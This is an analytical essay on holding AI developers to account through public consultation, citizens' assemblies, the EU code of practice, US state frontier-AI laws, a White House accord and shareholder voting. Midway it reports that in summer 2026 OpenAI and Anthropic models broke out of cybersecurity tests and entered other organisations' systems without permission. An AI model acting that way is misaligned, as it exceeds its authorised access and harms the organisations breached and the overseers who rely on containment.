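Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In 2023 it asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and evaluate principles. Anthropic removed duplicates, slightly changed the wording and trained a research model on the result. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), it later used one of the public's principles to train a model that it released.

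Participants in this experiment produced something close to usable rules, whereas OpenAI had to infer rules from people's rankings. A reader could compare the public's principles with Anthropic's own and ask why the company had used one clause and not another. But Anthropic had not decided in advance how it would edit the principles or choose which to accept.

Meta's Community Forums also aim to be representative, unlike the Oversight Board. Ovadya and colleagues say the forums only inform Meta's policies and product decisions. Meta has promised to answer the board's recommendations, so a small appointed body has a firmer claim to a reply than the members of the public in the forums.

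### How much power a consultation transfers

Ovadya and colleagues propose six Democracy Levels to describe how much of a decision an organisation hands over to a democratic process. They took the idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes from the driver to the machine in stages. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
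|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| L1 | Informs the company | The company interprets the public's recommendations as it wishes |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision | The rules take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure or criteria set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the rules if they are feasible and within the agreed remit |
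| L4 | Makes binding decisions that a set event triggers | A new process starts automatically, for example before the company deploys a model |
| L5 | Also governs the process itself | The public process controls when and how people revise the rules |

They place Anthropic's experiment and Meta's forums at L1. OpenAI's study belongs there too, since the company interpreted the responses and made the decisions. The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts reach L4, but its policy advice is only L1.

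A company that quietly shelves a consultation and a company that must publicly answer every recommendation can both be at L1, because neither has given up the decision. The scale can therefore miss the main purpose of a comply-or-explain rule, which is to require that public answer. The framework has separate questions about whether outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and whether watchdogs check that the organisation keeps its promises, but these do not determine the level.

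Comply-or-explain could reach L2 if recommendations took effect by default and the developer had to name its possible grounds for refusal beforehand. For example, an assembly might tell a developer not to let its chatbot send unprompted messages to children. If the developer had already agreed to refuse only recommendations that were unlawful, technically impossible or likely to increase a measured risk, it could not refuse this one because the messages increase use of the product. If it cited a risk, readers could ask for the measurement. Anthropic could have reached L2 in 2023 by setting out such criteria before it saw the public's principles.

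A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation could bind itself to a bad decision if participants were uninformed or unrepresentative. They suggest using different levels for different decisions, and say that a binding decision could expire after, for example, two years. Two of the paper's authors worked at Meta's AI laboratory, a possible conflict of interest in grading Meta, though the grades it received were not favourable.

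### The campaign for binding assemblies

The British campaign group Pull the Plug calls on the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and be bound by their decisions. Harry Atkinson set it up in late 2025 with Frieda Lurken, who had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

The group joined a march in London on 28 February 2026, which Transformer called the biggest AI protest yet in the UK. The coalition behind the march asked the government to back binding assemblies, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). Within the coalition, PauseAI (2026) wanted a global pause on the most advanced AI research, while Pull the Plug focused on the harms of existing products.

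Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that hundreds of people joined another march on 5 December. Pull the Plug planned to follow the march with a discussion of the results of what it called "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI".

The campaign's demand would bind the government, which would then have to bind developers through law or regulation. This can reach a company that refuses to cooperate, but parliament can still change or reject the assembly's decisions, as happened to the French climate convention. A developer could also agree to be bound directly, at L3 or above, which avoids parliament but depends on the company keeping its commitment.

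There is a serious case for giving the public more than an advisory role. Ovadya and colleagues think it is strongest where a decision affects people outside the organisation, those people cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost of involving them. Releasing a dangerous model could meet all three conditions. Abiri (2024) adds in *Public Constitutional AI* that a company choosing the principles for its own models is asking the public to trust it with political choices. He proposes that a country's citizens help draft a constitution that developers must use to train every leading model operating there.

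Public dissatisfaction gives the demand some support. The University of Edinburgh recommends a standing citizens' assembly on AI and cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions on AI. But the survey does not show that respondents want an assembly's decisions to be binding.

### Whether members know enough

Critics of binding assemblies doubt that ordinary people can make good decisions about a technical subject, and point to widespread mistakes about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Supporters reply that assembly members, unlike poll respondents, have time to hear evidence and question experts. Organisers often pay members so that they can afford to take part.

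This reply works well for questions of value, such as whether companies should sell AI companions to children. Personal experience can also count as expertise. In the trial with 500 Americans, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although the researchers had not defined anyone as an expert.

Binding decisions by citizens' assemblies work less well for technical thresholds. An assembly might require a developer to delay any model that fails a certain test, without knowing that safe models often fail it. If the decision is binding, the developer has to delay the model or break its commitment. Under comply-or-explain, it can refuse and publish the test's error rate, which evaluators can check. An assembly's decision on how much risk is acceptable could still be binding.

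### A national panel and a global product

A British assembly would represent people in Britain, but a developer may sell the same model around the world. If a British assembly wanted a chatbot to refuse a kind of political content that a Brazilian assembly wanted it to provide, a model with one set of rules could not satisfy both.

For many products, a developer could follow different rules in different countries. OpenAI says that future work could define several sets of defaults to reflect different value systems. Abiri sees national rules as an advantage because he thinks rules gain legitimacy from a particular political community. Countries can regulate the medicines sold within their borders, and they could reasonably regulate chatbots too.

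Local rules do not help when the harm crosses borders. If a model could help someone attack computer networks anywhere, people in other countries have as much at stake as those where the developer is based. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give the public a role in international AI governance, wants both community assemblies and global deliberation. Ovadya and colleagues argue that selection by lot can work at any scale, including globally. But a global assembly would need some authority to enforce its decisions, and there is no world government to do that.

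A duty to respond works better than binding decisions when panels conflict. If a British and a Brazilian panel disagreed, the developer could explain to the British panel why it had followed the Brazilian one, or why it had chosen a third course. If both panels' decisions were binding, its only lawful option might be to withdraw from one of the countries.

### Who sets the question

Whoever chooses the questions in a public consultation can determine much of its outcome. OpenAI based its prompts on parts of the Model Spec that people could plausibly see as subjective, such as the rules on empathy, erotica and political manipulation. Participants could influence how a chatbot talks about politics, but the survey did not ask how much testing a model should undergo before release or whether OpenAI should build it at all.

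Campaigners can also steer an assembly. House of the People, a British grassroots group, held one in July 2025 with 85 members chosen by lottery. The group's *The People's Charter* says that a national grassroots movement set the programme, and that the group wanted change "in the face of wealth inequality, genocide and climate breakdown". In the charter, the members demanded taxes on wealth and an end to arms sales to countries that violate international law. An opponent could easily say that the organisers chose the subjects to get the answers they wanted, though the members may have reached these views freely, and 75 local assemblies had contributed ideas beforehand. The group also lists an assembly on AI, probably the one that Pull the Plug planned to discuss after its December march.

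An organiser with less at stake can reduce this problem. The AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss university, ran an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland (EPFL AI Center, 2025). The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses for recruitment, and the centre surveyed residents' opinions beforehand. A university that researches AI has its own interest in the subject, but it does not have to carry out the recommendations. Another option is to let former assembly members choose the questions, as German-speaking Belgium does.

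A loaded question does more damage when the result is binding, because nobody can reject the result by pointing out that the question was unfair. If the developer only has to respond, it can publicly argue that the question was unfair, and the assembly can reply. To stop the developer from avoiding awkward subjects, a planned release of a major new model could automatically trigger an assembly, as at L4, even if the recommendations were not binding. An independent body would write the question, and the developer would have to respond to the recommendations before releasing the model.

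## AI rules on safety frameworks and external evaluation

OpenAI chose which of the public's wishes to answer, but some laws now give developers less choice about what to explain. The EU has binding rules for general-purpose AI models and an optional code on how to meet them. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and a voluntary accord with the White House adds outside auditors.

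| Regime | Standard | Who wrote it | What the developer must explain | To whom | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The code, or another adequate way of meeting the Act | Independent experts | How it meets the Act | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | The developer's safety framework | The developer | Material changes to the framework | The public | $1 million per violation |
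| New York, RAISE Act | The developer's safety framework | The developer | Material changes to the framework | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer's safety framework | The developer | Material changes to the framework | The public, and an auditor from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | The developer's internal controls | The developer | Nothing in public | A committee of its own board | None |

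### The European code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act words these duties broadly. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI rules, legislators left the details to a code of practice because the technology was so new.

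Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, with input from companies and other interested groups. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show how they do so.

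The European arrangement resembles the British division between principles and provisions, except that a British company explains its departures in public and nobody has to approve its reasons. A developer that rejects the European code has to satisfy a regulator, and the public may never see its explanation.

The Commission also made signing attractive. It said in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that its enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they followed the code. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A developer with a good alternative to the code may therefore sign anyway, just as some British boards comply with a provision that does not suit them.

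### Who signed, and why Meta refused

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Anthropic is also on the Commission's list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to *Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice*, a post on a privacy forum. He added that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

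Kaplan's statement is so general that any developer could have published it. It does not identify a measure that goes too far or a term whose meaning is unclear. Meta could easily have been more specific. For example, the Act lets a developer evaluate its own models, while the code asks it to bring in outsiders. If Kaplan had cited that difference, readers could have compared the two texts, seen that he had a point, and asked what Meta would do instead.

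Meta did not have to give the public a reason, because the Act requires it only to meet its legal duties. Meta's statement is an example of what a company may say when it can choose how much to explain.

### Two reasons for not using outside evaluators

The code requires signatories to have outside evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitably qualified experts.

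The code therefore specifies in advance which reasons for not complying are acceptable, as Ovadya and colleagues suggest doing for public consultations. A signatory cannot skip the external evaluation because it would delay a launch or cost too much. British companies have more freedom, since they can give any reason for departing from a provision.

The exception for missing experts is fairly easy to check. The AI Office can ask which evaluators the developer approached, when, and what access it offered them. If a developer contacted one organisation a week before release, it did not search properly. The exception for similar models leaves more to the developer's judgement. Two models can have nearly the same design and score alike on most tests, yet one may be much better at finding software flaws. An outside test might be the best way to discover this, but the exception lets the developer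 skip it if it has already concluded that the models are alike.

This requirement was disputed while experts were drafting the code. CSIS reports that companies thought it went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but during the first year the Commission could not punish breaches. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to fix problems and have a model taken off the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not postpone these powers.

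The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in these matters, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected developers either to have signed the code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way.

Some of the European Commission's questions to AI developers come close to imposing a duty to respond to outside recommendations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators and how they handled outside safety recommendations. Developers must answer these questions. If a company ignores the request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not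 answering.

However, the answers go to the Commission. A developer that did not follow an evaluator's advice to retest a model could tell the Commission's AI Office that the advice was based on an outdated version. The evaluator could best judge that claim but might never hear of it. The Oversight Board, by contrast, can read and dispute Meta's reply to each of its recommendations.

The AI Office also has few people to check what developers write. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

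The first formal cases under the AI Act may concern incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that their models had broken out of cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against them as early as December, according to unnamed sources in a report relayed by Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the decision could slip into January.

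*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies in these cases. Any decision would be the first evidence of how the Commission treats a developer whose account of its safety measures does not match what happened.

### Three state laws and a standard the developer writes

The American state laws are based on a document that the developer writes itself. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply from January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that SB 315 closely follows the other two laws.

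The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

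DLA Piper (2026) notes that the developer must also follow its own framework. This makes the framework stronger than a voluntary pledge, because a developer that breaks it can face a fine. But the state does not tell the developer how much risk is acceptable or which test results should stop a release.

Under SB 53, a developer has to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is the part of the law most like comply-or-explain, because the old framework serves as the standard and the developer has to explain any material departure from it.

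Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give outside evaluators four weeks with each new model, then cuts this to one week. Anyone can compare the two versions and read the developer's reason for the change. If the reason is that evaluators finished their last three reviews in five days, the evaluators can confirm or deny it. Readers of a Danish data ethics statement could hold a company to an earlier promise only if the company had chosen to make one.

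But SB 53 does not define an adequate justification. "We have updated our approach in light of experience" might be enough. Under the FRC's criteria, the developer would at least be expected to describe the new risk and what it is doing about it.

The law also gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that promises evaluators four weeks breaks the law if it gives them three, but if it promises only "appropriate access", it can give them three days and argue that this was appropriate. British boards cannot protect themselves this way because the FRC writes the code.

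### From optional evaluators to compulsory audits

California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar requirement, which was removed after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Both states instead ask developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

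Illinois requires more of large developers, which must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But a developer that used no outside evaluators only has to say so. This is a disclosure rule, since the law does not make outside evaluation the norm or require developers to justify going without it. A legislature could turn it into comply-or-explain by requiring developers to give their reason, within the constitutional limits on compelling companies to speak.

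Illinois was also the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that this requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

The auditor will check whether the developer has followed its own framework. This is more than British auditors do for most of the governance code, and it could catch a developer that claims to have run a test it skipped. But an auditor could also give a clean report to a developer that follows a weak framework, such as one that allows a model to be released after it fails a safety test.

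The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could pay at most $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois, but could be fined $600 million under the AI Act.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on the safety of their most advanced models. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI business, now listed as SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the terms. Each company must have:

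- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and sees that the company fixes any problems

The accord set no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by the January deadline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

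Each company's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for settling the standards for the controls that the auditor will assess. The auditor could criticise the draft standards, but its formal task is to say whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company intends a control to flag only the most obvious misbehaviour, and the control does so reliably, the auditor can truthfully report that it works.

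The accord does not oblige companies to publish the auditor's findings or respond to them in public. The board committee may demand good reasons from managers, but customers and residents will not hear them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law later might make sense.

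The government has been even less open about another voluntary scheme, which lets it review advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that it has kept the rules private, which has annoyed smaller developers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer has departed from the rules.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In 2023, Anthropic committed in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause if its safety measures did not keep up with its models. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. It also promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

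By the FRC's criteria, this is a fairly good explanation. Anthropic made the change public, gave a reason critics can engage with, and described what it would do instead. Readers can check whether the risk reports appear and who reviews them.

Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and they were just as free to carry on if it paused, so the company needed to show what had changed to explain why a commitment that made sense then no longer did. It could fairly point to slow progress on regulation and to faster rivals. But a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because a company with no competitors gives up little by waiting. Any developer could also use the same argument to drop almost any safety measure that puts it at a disadvantage.

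Anthropic's explanation informed the public but did not preserve the standard. SB 53 was already in force and requires only that a developer justify such a change. Because the commitment was part of Anthropic's own framework, the company had to explain the change only once. If the commitment had been an external standard, it would have remained the norm, and Anthropic would have had to explain its departure every year.

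### A dispute over OpenAI's own wording

In the same month, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without required safeguards. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level in case the model pursued aims its developer had not intended.

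OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, which it did not think this model could do.

OpenAI's answer is more specific than Meta's reason for rejecting the European code. Readers can read the passage and judge which interpretation is more natural, and an evaluator with access could test how long the model works unaided. But OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it and then explained what it had meant. A British company that finds a provision ambiguous cannot resolve the ambiguity by saying what it intended, because the FRC wrote the text and publishes guidance on it.

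If a developer finds that it drafted a rule badly, it should correct the rule and publish its justification before the release that the rule affects. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether the change is a clarification or an exception.

### OpenAI's reply to 22 recommendations

OpenAI has also come close to comply-or-explain without a law requiring it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for harmful purposes. Anyone can download these models, so OpenAI could not withdraw them later. It asked outside experts, including the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio, to review its methods.

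The reviewers made 22 recommendations and labelled 12 highly urgent. OpenAI reported, in the document it published with the models, that it had acted on 11 recommendations, including nine of the urgent ones. It listed the three urgent recommendations it had not followed and gave reasons.

One of them was to drop a set of biology questions because some might contain errors. OpenAI kept the set, saying that only a few questions were in doubt, the rest were still informative, and dropping the set would prevent comparison with earlier models. This explanation is specific enough that a biologist can count the faulty questions and a critic can reply that OpenAI could have removed only those.

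OpenAI's reply is better than most of the British explanations that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues read, and it appeared with the models, when readers were most likely to be interested. Because the reviewers had labelled the urgent recommendations, OpenAI could not hide its refusal of one among its acceptances of minor ones. But it rejected 11 recommendations in all and singled out only the three urgent ones for explanation.

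The exercise was also an easy test of OpenAI's willingness to explain. OpenAI chose the reviewers and asked them about its methods, so most of their advice was about how to test the models and report the results. Advice to delay or cancel the release would have been much harder to accept. Meta's answers to its Oversight Board suggest that a company can be open about technical requests and still resist changes to its main product.

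### The case for a public minimum standard

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that a developer can publish its safety framework, follow it and still leave serious risks unaddressed, because no existing law requires its safety practices to be adequate. ARI says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that "no external standard stood in the way".

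ARI does not describe the individual cases there, but Anthropic's dropped commitment and the dispute over OpenAI's wording both fit its account. Its claim about existing law is right about the American states but too strong for Europe, where the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks and lets the Commission order them to do so.

ARI wants the US government to set and enforce minimum standards. Developers would contribute expertise but would not write the rules that bind them. Models would have to pass an evaluation before release, and developers would have to publish the results. The government could pause or prohibit a model that posed a substantial risk, under a procedure fixed in advance. ARI wants clear rules partly because the government has already intervened without them. In June 2026, the government effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI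 to hold one back temporarily.

The argument against comply-or-explain is strongest where a mistake would harm people who had no say in the decision. Under comply-or-explain, a developer may release a model that failed a safety test as long as it gives its reasons. If the model then helps someone cause a mass poisoning, the explanation does not help the victims. Britain does not rely on comply-or-explain for such dangers. The drugmaker Hikma may have the same person as chairman and chief executive if it explains why, but it must get a drug approved before selling it.

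Evidence also suggests that many developers do too little when left to themselves. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules. Companies may also run tests they do not report, but outsiders have no basis for relying on those tests.

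Someone has to check whether developers meet a minimum standard, and ARI says an independent private market for this work does not yet exist. It therefore wants the government to do the checking at first and later hand some of it to government-approved private firms. If ARI is right, the six companies in the White House accord have to hire auditors by the end of December from a market that barely exists. European developers may also find it easy to claim that they could not find a qualified evaluator.

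### The case for flexibility while the science is young

A fixed rule can become outdated quickly. Legislators have mostly identified the models they want to cover by the amount of computing used to train them, and CSIS shows how poorly this can work. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also covered cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just used distillation to produce a strong model at low cost. But a developer could have avoided the provision by getting the same result with another technique, and New York dropped it.

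California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related point when he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the later state bills that CSIS examined included this requirement.

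Safety tests have the same problem. A minimum standard might require every model to score below a certain level on a test of biological knowledge. If researchers later found that the test measured textbook recall rather than the ability to make a weapon, the law would hold back harmless models and might let a dangerous one through. A developer allowed to depart from the standard could point this out and use a better test. CSIS found that companies prefer flexible frameworks because they want to suit decisions to their own products and structure. But companies also benefit from weak rules, so their preference is poor evidence that flexibility is safer.

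Politics also limits how strict these laws can be. American states passed the modest bills that matched what companies were already doing, while the strictest bills failed. A legislature that insisted on firm minimum standards might have ended up with no law. But this limit can change, since Illinois passed mandatory audits a year after California dropped them. Most of the technology lobby opposed the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

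These arguments support letting developers depart from a technical rule when they have a better method, but they do not show that each developer should write the rule. The European code lets a company comply with the Act in its own way, but independent experts wrote the code and a regulator decides whether the company's method is good enough.

Scientific uncertainty is also a weaker objection to some requirements than to others. Researchers may disagree for years about which score on a biology test shows that a model is dangerous, but a law can still require a developer to give evaluators access, publish the evaluators' findings and respond to their recommendations.

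## Who could enforce explanations by AI developers

A duty to respond to evaluators achieves little unless somebody can act on a bad response. Britain relies on shareholders to do this, but they often fail to act even though they have the votes to remove a board. Outside shareholders at most of the leading American AI developers do not have enough votes to remove the board.

### Who controls the leading developers

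Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Class A shares it sold to the public carry 49.9% of the votes, regardless of how many exist. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with the other 50.1%. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. They could do so when most founders cannot agree, because the Class F share then votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

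A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before its share sale, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the head of a national security think tank. Because they gain nothing if an early release lifts the share price, they may be better placed than shareholders to judge a safety explanation. They can also replace directors. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

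A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, almost the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation would mostly be judging explanations that its own board members had approved. OpenAI may also list on the stock market. In June 2026 it filed preliminary paperwork with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, but had not decided when to list, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

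Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, shortly before SpaceX listed in June 2026 (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman and controls more than 82% of the votes (AFP, *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'*, 2026). Only holders of Class B shares can dismiss him, and he controls those votes too (Fortune, 2026). He has also used an exemption that lets SpaceX operate without a majority of independent directors.

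Before SpaceX's listing, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) wrote to the company citing the principle of one share, one vote. Investors still bought $75 billion of shares. Past returns gave them little reason to refuse. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that newly listed technology companies with several classes of shares had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class had lagged by 2.4 points.

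### How 6% of the shares can outvote the rest

Alphabet, which owns Google, also has several classes of shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a financial data vendor's analysis, gives the numbers as of April 2026.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sold to the public | 5.824 billion | 1 | 5.824 billion |
| B, held almost entirely by insiders | 0.836 billion | 10 | 8.358 billion |
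| C, sold to the public and given to staff | 5.456 billion | 0 | 0 |
| All classes | 12.116 billion | | 14.181 billion |

The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes, or about 7.47 billion. If all of those votes come from Class B shares, the two men own about 747 million shares, or 6.2% of the 12.116 billion in existence. All other shareholders have about 6.71 billion votes, so the founders would win by more than 700 million even if everyone else voted against them.

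Mark Zuckerberg, a founder of Meta, can decide its shareholder votes alone. He has 3.42 billion votes, according to *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's analysis of the 2026 annual meeting. Its percentages imply that he cast about 69% of the votes on shareholders' proposals.

### Shareholder votes on AI in 2026

Shareholders of both companies voted this year on proposals about AI. The boards opposed the proposals, and all of them failed. The table also shows estimates of how the votes would have gone without the founders' votes. The Alphabet estimate excludes all Class B votes, while the Meta estimate excludes only Zuckerberg's.

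| Proposal | Support | Estimated support without founders |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on oversight of data used in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: outside assessment of AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: formal oversight of AI by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta: report on oversight of data used in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
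| Alphabet: one share, one vote | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta: change to the dual-class structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |

The Alphabet estimates are probably a little high because they assume that every Class B share voted with the board. If any of those shares abstained or backed a proposal, support among the other shareholders was lower than estimated.

Even on these generous figures, none of the AI proposals won a majority of the other shareholders, so the founders' control is only part of the obstacle. Outside investors were willing to oppose the board over their own rights and executive pay. Excluding Class B shares, only an estimated 41% of Alphabet's votes supported its executives' pay. Many of the same investors evidently did not think the AI proposals were worth supporting, perhaps because they disliked the wording or trusted the company.

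The misinformation proposal came closest to a request for an external evaluation. Under it, the board would have commissioned a third party to assess what more Alphabet could do to limit false information, according to PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation*, from an investor network's database of resolutions. The board replied that governance based on the company's AI Principles already mitigated the risk, according to the summary in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. That reply contains nothing a reader can check, but Alphabet's founders control the shareholder vote, so the board did not need a more convincing one.

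The audit committee proposal may have had more influence than you would expect from its 3.7% support. In arguing against it, the board pointed to a Risk and Compliance Committee that Alphabet had set up in October 2025. The vendor's analysis treats the proposal as the only one that could be said to have influenced the company, but it offers no evidence that shareholders prompted the new committee, which met once in 2025.

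Founders' votes can also keep a subject off later ballots. Under SEC rules, a company can exclude a repeat proposal that won less than 5% at its first vote. More than a tenth of the other shareholders supported the audit committee proposal, but Alphabet could probably exclude it next year.

### Harms that do not lower the share price

Investors have a financial reason to care about a safety failure only if it costs the company money. Alphabet's executives have a similar incentive because part of their pay depends on total shareholder return, according to Alphabet (2026). Chief executive Sundar Pichai's 2022 award paid out at twice its target, and the shares were worth about $423 million at the end of 2025.

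Suppose a developer can earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model three months early, but the early release has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost the public $500 billion, an expected loss of $5 billion. If the courts would make the company pay no more than $50 billion, the expected cost to its shareholders is only $500 million. They gain $1.5 billion on average, while society as a whole loses $3 billion. A perfectly informed shareholder who cared only about returns would accept a poor explanation for the release.

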